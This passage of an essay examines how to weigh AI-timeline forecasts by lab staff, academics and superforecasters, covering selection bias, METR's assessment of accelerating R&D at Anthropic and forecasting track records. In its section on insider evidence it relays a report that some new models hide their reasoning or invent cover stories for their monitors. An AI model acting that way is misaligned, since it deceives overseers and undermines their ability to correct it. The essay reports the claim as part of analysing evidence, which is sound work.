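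Selection can explain the survey's results without any conversions if theists are about 15 times as likely as other philosophers to choose the field, since 34 of the 136 theists had chosen it, compared with only 13 of the other 795. That is plausible for a subject that matters so much more to believers. In a later survey, published by the philosopher Helen De Cruz in 2018, many philosophers of religion said that their faith or upbringing had drawn them to the subject. Some had since changed their minds, in both directions. These are volunteers' recollections, but they fit selection much better than mass conversion.

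Philosophers who leave the field may add to the imbalance. Keith Parsons, an atheist who had written on philosophy of religion for years, announced in 2010 that he was giving it up because he could no longer take the case for theism seriously. If others leave for the same reason, the field loses the people who found that case weakest. Paul Draper and Ryan Nichols (2013) argue that influence also plays a part, because philosophers of religion are prone to biased reasoning and to pressure from the religious groups many of them belong to.

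Checking the arguments isn't enough to cancel selection, since theists and atheists who have both spent careers on them haven't converged. In another survey, De Cruz and Johan De Smedt found that theist philosophers rated arguments for God's existence as stronger than atheist philosophers did. Prior belief may have affected these ratings, or people may believe what they find well supported. An outsider can't tell which from the ratings, but she can at least avoid treating the specialists' majority as strong evidence for theism, just as an employee's belief counts for little at a company that believers are ten times as likely to join. The majority isn't evidence for atheism either, since the specialists' arguments would be just as good or bad if atheists had written them all.

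### Learning why you believe something

Selection and influence raise a problem for the experts themselves. The philosopher G. A. Cohen learned at Oxford to accept a sharp distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried") and statements that are true because of how the world is. He later noticed that Harvard students of his generation mostly rejected the distinction. Both he and they had good arguments, but he would probably have rejected it too if he had studied there.

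Roger White, in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), doubts that discovering an irrelevant cause of a belief, as Cohen did, by itself undermines the belief. Every belief has causes, and many true ones began with a lucky choice of school. Such a discovery should worry someone only when it reveals something else, such as a disagreement with people who are equally well placed to know, or a sign that the method that produced the belief often goes wrong.

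Katia Vavova proposes in *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) that a person should lower her confidence to the extent that she has good reason, independent of the disputed arguments, to think she is mistaken. Lacking independent proof of her own reliability is not enough. Nobody can prove their reliability without relying on some of their own faculties, so that standard would undermine every belief.

Suppose a lab employee expects powerful AI in 2029 and realizes that she would probably have said 2045 if she had taken a university job. By Vavova's test, this doesn't require her to give up 2029, since she may have learned something at the lab. But the experiments that assigned people to sides at random give her some reason for doubt that doesn't depend on any argument about AI. They show that a role changes what people believe even when it has no connection with the facts. She can't dismiss that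 doubt by reviewing the case for 2029 again and finding it convincing, because the participants also reviewed arguments and found their own side's convincing.

A reader who weighs the reasons for herself is also influenced by where she went to school and which essays her friends recommended. If she already expects AI to be overhyped, she will probably think of more objections to a trend line than to a sceptic's analogy.

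### Evidence that only insiders have

Bensinger ended by saying he didn't expect everyone to share his estimate of the risk, because not everyone had his evidence. Company staff can say this with more justification than most people. The Indian Express reports that between July and October 2026 Anthropic finished training three models that it hadn't released. An employee who has used them knows something about the pace of progress that outsiders can't learn from any paper.

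Such evidence is a good reason to give insiders more weight, but anybody at a lab can claim to have it, including people who have seen nothing remarkable. Parekh relays an Axios report in which more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI describe the alarm there. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe that their most capable models can be safely released. Some of the sources say that the newest models hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them. That would be important evidence, but a reader of the article can't examine any examples of it.

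How much an insider's alarm adds depends on what she thought before. Suppose a test of an unreleased model would convince 80% of doubters if powerful AI were close and 20% if it weren't. A doubter's change of mind after seeing the test then has a likelihood ratio of 4. But if 90% of the staff were already convinced and would stay convinced whatever the test showed, 98% of the staff would be convinced afterwards if powerful AI were close and 92% if it weren't. The opinion of a convinced employee picked at random would then have a ratio of only 1.07. The test is equally informative in both cases, but her opinion reflects almost none of that information because she would probably have held it anyway.

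In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that people with inside information had been "shouting from the rooftops" that it made the situation look grim. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) He asks why anybody was surprised when outside investigators agreed. He overlooks that a listener could reasonably have thought many of those people would have raised the alarm whatever they had learned. She would learn more by sending in someone who expected to find little.

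### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, did roughly that. Four of its researchers worked on data inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any change came from using AI in research, and what might stop it. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at another safety organisation, had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

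METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised the team. The main measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and saw no strong evidence of an obstacle that would stop progress in the next twelve months.

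Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published earlier because it includes newer models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. On this question, insiders had better evidence than outsiders, and it supported a faster pace.

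METR didn't get this figure by asking staff. In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, employees using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because people answered with little effort and one person's speedup isn't the company's. The two figures needn't conflict, because somebody who does 55% of her work twelve times faster and the rest at the old speed finishes all of it only about twice as fast. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the survey's sample size, its wording and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anyone who took the twelvefold figure as inside information about Anthropic's progress would have been badly misled, even though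 the employees were probably sincere.

The benchmark figure also has weaknesses. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and METR acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a small website, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. In a study published later in November, OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones, which also considered OpenAI's data richer than METR's.

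### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that material had been removed and which conclusions depended on it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible obstacles. That analysis matters most for forecasts because it bears on whether the acceleration will continue.

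Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His reason may be a good one, but readers still have to take METR's word for the evidence that mattered most, so they have to judge how far to trust METR.

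Mother Jones, an American magazine, collects the main criticisms. METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation and would lose its access to the company if that ended. One co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules so that anyone who receives such an offer must step aside. It has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. However, METR takes no money from the labs, though it does use their models for free, and no employee held shares in Anthropic at the time.

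It is hard to say which way these ties would push the result. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. But legislators worried about runaway AI dislike it, and the company's chief executive had just called for a slowdown. METR's staff belong to a small community that worries about AI risk, which could bias them towards an alarming answer. Their low expectations beforehand count against this. So does the disagreement within the team that NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions, since a group determined to reach one answer would probably have hidden it.

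METR's access also let it catch Anthropic understating its progress. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. The difference is small, but a reader who assumed that AI companies always exaggerate, and so lowered the public figure, would have moved it in the wrong direction.

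Six weeks before the report, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this kind of arrangement isn't good enough and that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. After the report, she told critics that the debate needed far more concrete evidence.

Newer agreements give assessors somewhat more freedom. Anthropic has since given six METR researchers access close to an employee's. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company gave up its right to block their publications and may ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal is justified. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo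 Research, can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI also chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, so the evidence Apollo hears could be selective even if Apollo is entirely independent.

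### Interviews with company staff

Palisade Research chose the twelve people it interviewed. The sample is admittedly unrepresentative, and Palisade had its own reasons for making the videos. SMARTmania reports that the series followed the September resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who said on leaving that OpenAI and Anthropic were gambling with people's lives, and that Palisade says it broadly agrees with him. Only one of the twelve, Jeffrey Ladish, had worked at Anthropic, and he had already left because he thinks AI needs real government oversight.

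An earlier interview project, *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), had the same problem. It warns that everyone interviewed already took the idea of AI as an existential risk at least somewhat seriously. The warning is honest, but it doesn't show how different the answers would have been with other people.

The Palisade interviews are good evidence that some people with inside experience hold very worried views, but almost no evidence of how many do. If only one in 200 people at a company of 5,000 shared Geoffrey Irving's views, that would be 25 people, more than the 22 Palisade filmed across three companies.

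The interviewees' arguments can be judged separately from how many interviewees there are. A viewer can do little with Irving's estimate of a one-in-two chance of human extinction except decide how far to trust him. He also told Reuters that AI companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate before slowing down, and that they could stop on their own. Anyone can examine that claim by asking what a company would lose by stopping and whether its rivals would continue, and how Palisade found Irving doesn't affect the answers.

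## Checking the discount against forecasts that have come due

Someone who can't judge an argument can sometimes wait and see who was right. Nobody will know for years whether AI is about to do most jobs, but the people who disagree about it have also forecast test scores, prices and company revenues, and some of those forecasts have come due.

Comparing past forecasts with outcomes can help show whether experts' views reflected knowledge rather than selection or influence, though it can't separate selection from influence. If experts lean one way only because of who joined or who pays, equally informed outsiders should usually be closer to the truth. If the experts were closer, they either knew more or were lucky, and a large discount would have made the forecast worse.

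Once the outcome is known, a listener can work out which discount would have been right. Let $a$ be the experts' forecast, $c$ the outsiders' forecast and $t$ what happened. The best discount moves the experts' forecast towards the outsiders' by this share of the gap:

$$d = \frac{t-a}{c-a}$$

If experts said 2027, outsiders said 2035 and the event came in 2029, the best discount $d$ was a quarter of the gap between the two forecasts. If the event came in 2026, $d$ is negative and any discount would have made the forecast less accurate. If $d$ is above 1, even replacing the experts' forecast with the outsiders' would not have been a large enough correction.

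### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the expert panel on AI, also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. In the tournament, 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four results in AI.

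| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

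In 2022, switching from the AI experts' numbers to the superforecasters', on the grounds that AI experts overrate AI, would have made all four forecasts worse. The experts did poorly too, since answering 50% every time would have beaten both groups.

The domain experts also expected more from green technology than the superforecasters did, but there they were too optimistic. The median expert thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the median superforecaster thought $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The discount that would have corrected the experts' forecasts was four times the gap between the groups for hydrogen and about twice the gap for carbon capture, but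 it was negative for the AI results.

So the experts in both fields may have had the same optimistic bias, and AI happened to beat expectations. Van den Steen's model would predict that bias if people choose the field they overrate. The AI results are still some evidence that AI experts knew more, but the hydrogen and carbon capture questions weaken that evidence.

Across all resolved questions, experts working in their own domain and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Individual forecasters from both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but they didn't beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions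 concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

The Institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views on long-run risk deserve more trust, but it found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their long-run forecasts. Giving more weight to the accurate participants would therefore barely have changed the group's average view of the risks by 2100. The correlations may be low because short-run and long-run forecasting take different skills, or because 38 questions are too few to show who has skill. If nine-tenths of the variation in accuracy scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as less than 0.1, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 169 people.

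### Enthusiasts who forecast one year ahead

The people who answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, came much closer to being a group picked for short timelines than the tournament's domain experts did. The AI Digest recruited them mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, and asked them to forecast what AI would do by the end of 2025. Half of the 421 respondents expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results.

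| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
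| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Discounting these forecasts for enthusiasm would have made them more accurate on SWE-bench Verified and public concern, and less accurate on everything else. The miss on revenue is the most surprising, because people who were probably more excited about AI than almost anyone else expected about half the companies' actual revenue.

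Within the group, however, the people with the shortest timelines were no more accurate. Those who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. Their average accuracy score on the AI research benchmarks was −0.014, against +0.059 for everyone else, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. Chance could easily produce that difference. The survey suggests that people who follow AI closely can forecast its test scores a year ahead, but it gives no reason to prefer a forecaster who expects powerful AI in 2029 to one who expects it in 2040.

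Epoch AI points out why answering one of the two questions may not answer the other. Eli Lifland, who expects powerful AI soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away, disagree more about what benchmark scores mean than about how fast they will rise, and no benchmark result could settle what the scores mean.

### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has underestimated the pace of AI progress more often than the AI Digest's readers have. In late 2025 the panel's median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming tasks, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

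The jump was smaller than the percentages suggest because the set had only 15 problems. The forecast of 14% was about two problems and the result of 33% was five, so the forecast was about three too low. A note to the Institute's post adds that the four best earlier models had solved only one problem each, but three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to their total.

Experts and superforecasters on the panel usually gave similar forecasts. When they differed, experts tended to predict more progress, as the domain experts had in 2022. Forecasts varied much more within each group than between the two groups. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the programming problems by 2030, nearly twice the median expert's forecast.

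Mathematics produced the largest error. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve a problem of that kind in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. If the proof holds up, the surveyed researchers' median was about 28 years too late. Most of them were academics who held no company shares, but they would have been a poor neutral benchmark for judging other experts' forecasts.

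### Todd's comparison

Benjamin Todd, who writes a newsletter about artificial general intelligence, compared forecasts by several groups with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. For the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic, "and only a little".

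Most of his evidence comes from the expert panel, on which he sits. Most forecasters expected AI models to reach a three-hour *time horizon* by the end of 2026, meaning they would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person three hours. Models reached it in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of the year, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters thought that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. They were right, however, that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

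Todd has a stake in the answer. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. A finding that company leaders were nearly right helps to clear him. He also chose which forecasts to compare. In his favor, he reports his own errors in detail. Two of his five formal forecasts were wrong, both because they predicted much slower progress than occurred, and he had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027.

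His rule of thumb is that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, assuming six to 18 months would have worked pretty well. The rule is harder to apply to distant dates. Suppose company staff in 2026 forecast 2029 for AI that can do most jobs. If leaders' forecasts are up to a year too early, however far ahead they are, the corrected date is between 2029 and 2030. If events take up to three times as long as leaders say, it is between 2029 and 2035. Eighteen months of short-range forecasts can't show which version is correct.

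*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, offers another estimate. It described AI taking over AI research especially quickly, and its authors later calculated that events had moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At that pace, a three-year wait becomes 3.3 to 4.3 years. This is a much smaller correction than the three years a listener might have subtracted based on the evidence from debaters and drug trials. But the authors were assessing their own forecast, and the largest jumps in the scenario are not yet due.

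### One period of fast progress

Nearly all these results depended on whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew which would happen, and that his own forecasts were often halfway between the two. The faster progress continued. If it had fallen back, the superforecasters would have looked wise and company leaders foolish on mathematics, programming and revenue alike.

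Forecasts also depend on when people make them. Some AI Digest readers answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and others answered afterwards. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that o3's score of 24% on FrontierMath had already passed the first group's median forecast for the end of 2025. Comparing two groups who answered a few weeks apart might therefore measure only which group had seen the news.

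Checking forecasts before their deadlines makes forecasters seem to underestimate progress. If a model scores 40% on a benchmark in 2025, a forecast of 32% by the end of 2026 is already wrong, but a forecast of 90% could still come true even if the best score in October is 50%. Several of the panel forecasts that Todd discusses had end-of-2026 deadlines, so the ones that overestimated progress could not yet be proved wrong. One example is his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026, which he thinks may be too high.

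Benchmark scores are also an imperfect measure of a model's ability to do people's jobs. The tasks are well defined and have clear answers, companies train their models to do well on them, and OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems. Epoch AI cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's observation that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The forecasts about jobs and output support him, but the revenue figures don't, because customers paid far more for AI than even the enthusiasts expected.

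Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues from famous successes instead of a full record. He says the record on AI's capabilities seems to favor people who expect superintelligence soon over many of their critics. He notes that superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning the Olympiad gold medal, and that a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026 has held up well. But the Olympiad was one of 38 resolved questions in a tournament where experts and superforecasters were equally accurate overall, and the experts gave AI only an 8.6% chance of the medal.

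Kokotajlo's scenario raises the problem that Gelbach found with expert witnesses. If 200 people publish detailed predictions and each has a 2% chance of looking right through luck, about four of them will look right, and there is a 98% chance that at least one will. Readers remember those predictions. *2025 in AI predictions* is a better place to start than a list of successes because it collects bold statements regardless of how they turned out, including Anthony Aguirre's claim that humanity had "about a year or two left" to decide whether to replace itself with machines.

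Predictions made after an early success are a fairer test of a forecaster, because the listener picked out the forecaster before knowing how those predictions would turn out. *AI 2027* roughly meets this condition. Events happened somewhat later than it described, but it came closer than most other forecasts from the same time, so Kokotajlo's first success was probably more than luck.

### How much a short record should change a weight

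Researchers who combine expert opinions can already use track records. In the *classical model*, which *Expert Elicitation* describes, experts answer the question of interest along with questions from their field whose answers the researchers know. The researchers give more weight to experts who score better on the known questions. Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 professional studies that had used this method. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in all but one study when the same questions were used to set and test the weights. It did less well when the weights were tested on other questions.

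The gap between the known questions and the question of interest is much wider for AI timelines, because the known questions cover one to three years and the listener wants a date that may be decades away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes how to carry weights from one to the other as an open problem. It also mentions a contest run by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which superforecasters on the Hypermind platform underestimated AI progress by the widest margins. That result agrees with the 2022 tournament, but it adds less than a separate test would, since both concern the same surge in AI.

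The four AI results from 2022 show how much difference these problems make. Suppose a listener starts out trusting the domain experts and the superforecasters equally. Dividing the experts' probability for each result by the superforecasters' gives 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the four results were independent, she could multiply these ratios to get 65 and give the experts 98% of the weight.

But the results share a cause. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the four questions count as 1.6 independent ones under the formula for the effective number of opinions, and the ratio shrinks to about 5. She should also allow for the possibility that accuracy over three years does not predict accuracy over thirty at all.

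| How the listener treats the four AI results | Ratio in favor of the experts | Experts' share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| As four independent tests | 65 | 98% |
| As tests whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 5.3 | 84% |
| As a single test | 2.8 | 74% |
| Correlation of 0.5, and an even chance that the record is irrelevant to distant dates | 5.3 or 1 | 67% |

A weight of two to one for AI experts over superforecasters is therefore reasonable on this evidence, and 98% is not. The two-to-one weight applies only to AI, and results from the same tournament favor the superforecasters on hydrogen and carbon capture.

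The record of company leaders, by contrast, makes the listener in the earlier invented example more confident in her correction. She had doubled the staff's three-year wait, moving their date from 2029 to 2032, but was so unsure of this correction that the staff kept 31% of their weight. The middle of Todd's range also doubles the leaders' waits, so she has no reason to change the corrected date. Suppose she considers Todd's rule as uncertain as her own estimate, because it comes from one fast period, short forecasts and statements that he selected. Combining the two reduces her uncertainty about the shift from 0.75 to 0.53 on the logarithmic scale, and the staff then keep 47% of their weight. If she took the rule at face value, as a range that almost certainly contains the truth, they would keep about 76%.

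Future results will affect the weights unevenly. One tournament question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Domain experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A yes would shift the odds toward the experts by a factor of 9, while a no would shift them toward the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09, because both groups expected a no. Even if the superforecasters are right that powerful AI is far off, about 25 independent questions like this one would have to resolve no to offset a single success for the experts.

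## Combining forecasts from company staff, academics and superforecasters

A listener can combine the groups' forecasts into one date once she has estimated how biased each group is, how many independent opinions it holds and how accurate its earlier forecasts were. She first has to check that the groups were forecasting the same event, because at the end of 2026 most of them weren't.

### The latest dates and what they refer to

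The best-matched forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and are reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists gave the year in which they expected more than half the panel to agree that a certain kind of AI system exists. The system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

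Both dates assume that the panel will agree before 2100, and the median panelist gave that an 80% chance when the institute asked. On that assumption, experts put the chance at 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Somebody who held these views would think such a system more likely than not to exist only from about 2057, so 2050 is roughly seven years too early as the experts' date for AGI.

Panelists also had to predict what their colleagues will concede, and they may concede it some time after it becomes true. Readers objected to how the Forecasting Research Institute had presented the answers to an earlier question in this format, and the institute revised its report, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

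AI Impacts' forecast of 2042 is for machines that do *every* task, including physical ones, and its forecast of 2098 is for automating every occupation. Both forecasts are from December 2024. The respondents have written research papers, while the panel's "experts" also include industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, so neither group consists only of academics.

Forecasts are much earlier when AGI is defined more loosely. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, so the median answer is less than five years away. Oddly, 52%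 also said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is small, but selection is unlikely to explain most of the gap between 2098 and a date around 2030.

Of the three groups, company staff are the hardest to assign a forecast date. Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. Its chief executive's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines this as, among other things, AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but criticizes the prediction as imprecise and argues that it probably won't come true. The forecast is also the company's position, which its staff may not share. The August poll of Anthropic's staff asked individuals, but about a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, not powerful AI.

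The shortest recent timelines come from outside the companies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

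| Who forecast what | Date | Physical work included? | Has to be on sale? | Asked or published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: AI that replaces AI researchers | 2027 | No | No | November 2026 |
| Anthropic: "powerful AI" | Early 2027 | No | No | 2025 |
| Anthropic staff: Nobel-level discovery | 91% say by 2030 | No | No | August 2026 |
| Published researchers (Cybernews): AGI | Median within five years | No | No | October 2026 |
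| Published researchers (AI Impacts): every task | 2042 | Yes | No | December 2024 |
| Panel superforecasters: AGI | 2047, if before 2100 | No | Yes | April–May 2026 |
| Panel experts: AGI | 2050, if before 2100 | No | Yes | April–May 2026 |
| Published researchers (AI Impacts): every occupation | 2098 | Yes | No | December 2024 |

Only the expert and superforecaster panels answered the same question at the same time. The superforecasters' date is three years earlier than the experts', although superforecasters usually give the later date. The 23-year gap between Anthropic's 2027 and the experts' 2050 comes mostly from a difference in definitions, so it is a poor measure of bias.

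### An illustrative combination

In the example below, which uses invented numbers, three groups answered the same question, with the same definition, in the same month. Fifty company staff said 2030, 200 academics said 2040 and 40 superforecasters said 2047.

Suppose that each person's forecast error has a standard deviation of ten years, and that errors have a correlation of 0.4 among staff, 0.2 among academics and 0.3 among superforecasters. The spread of forecasts within each group would be smaller, about eight or nine years, because errors shared by the whole group don't add to it. Under the formula for the effective number of opinions, the groups then count as 2.4, 4.9 and 3.1 independent people. Dividing 100, the variance of one person's error, by these numbers gives the error variance of each group's average.

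Each group's weight is again proportional to 1 divided by its variance.

| | Staff | Academics | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the group's average | 41.2 | 20.4 | 31.8 |
| Weight | 23% | 47% | 30% |
| Uncertainty about the group's bias | 5 years | 3 years | 5 years |
| Variance including that uncertainty | 66.2 | 29.4 | 56.8 |
| New weight | 23% | 51% | 26% |

Using the dates as given, the weighted average of the staff's 2030 (23%), the academics' 2040 (47%) and the superforecasters' 2047 (30%) is about 2040.

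To correct the staff's forecast for selection, the listener moves its date five years later, to 2035, because she thinks people who expected AI early were more likely to join. She doesn't know any group's bias exactly, so she also adds the square of her uncertainty to each variance, as in the correction for sponsorship. The academics' date is now five years after the staff's and the superforecasters' date is twelve years after it, so the combined date is 2035 + 0.51 × 5 + 0.26 × 12, or about 2041.

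Academics and superforecasters have both tended to underestimate AI progress, so she moves their forecasts five years earlier, to 2035 and 2042 respectively. Company staff also forecast 2035. She gives the superforecasters a quarter of the weight, which makes the combined date about 2037.

When she corrected the staff forecasts by five years, the answer moved by one year. The same correction to the outsiders' forecasts moved it by four, because the two outside groups have 77% of the weight and staff have 23%. To move the answer five years by correcting the staff alone, she would have to believe that their forecasts are 22 years too early. In this example, a year of bias in the outside forecasts affects the answer more than three times as much as a year of bias in the staff forecasts, although people argue mostly about the bias of staff.

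### Whether five years is the right correction for outsiders

AI Impacts' researchers have moved their date earlier every time they revised it. Portfolio lists their dates as 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. People who already use all the evidence can't predict which way they will revise next, because if they knew they would say 2037 next year, they should say so now. Three consecutive revisions in the same direction therefore suggest that researchers react too slowly. But three isn't many, and the last two both followed the surge that began with ChatGPT.

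The panel's forecasts of AI's time horizon at the end of 2026 show the same lag. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model whose time horizon nearly matched those forecasts.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts that this kind of record is strong evidence about jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show that real research work is messier, that AI manages much shorter tasks there, and that OpenAI's figures from June to October grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. If he is right, outsiders who underestimated progress on test scores may have been about right on how soon AI will do people's work, and the listener should correct them by less. Moving their forecast two years earlier instead of five would give a combined date of 2039.

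The choice of scale matters about as much. If she averages the logarithms of the waits (4, 14 and 21 years from 2026) with the original weights, the combined date before any correction is 2038 instead of 2040. That two-year difference is larger than the effect of correcting the staff forecast for selection.

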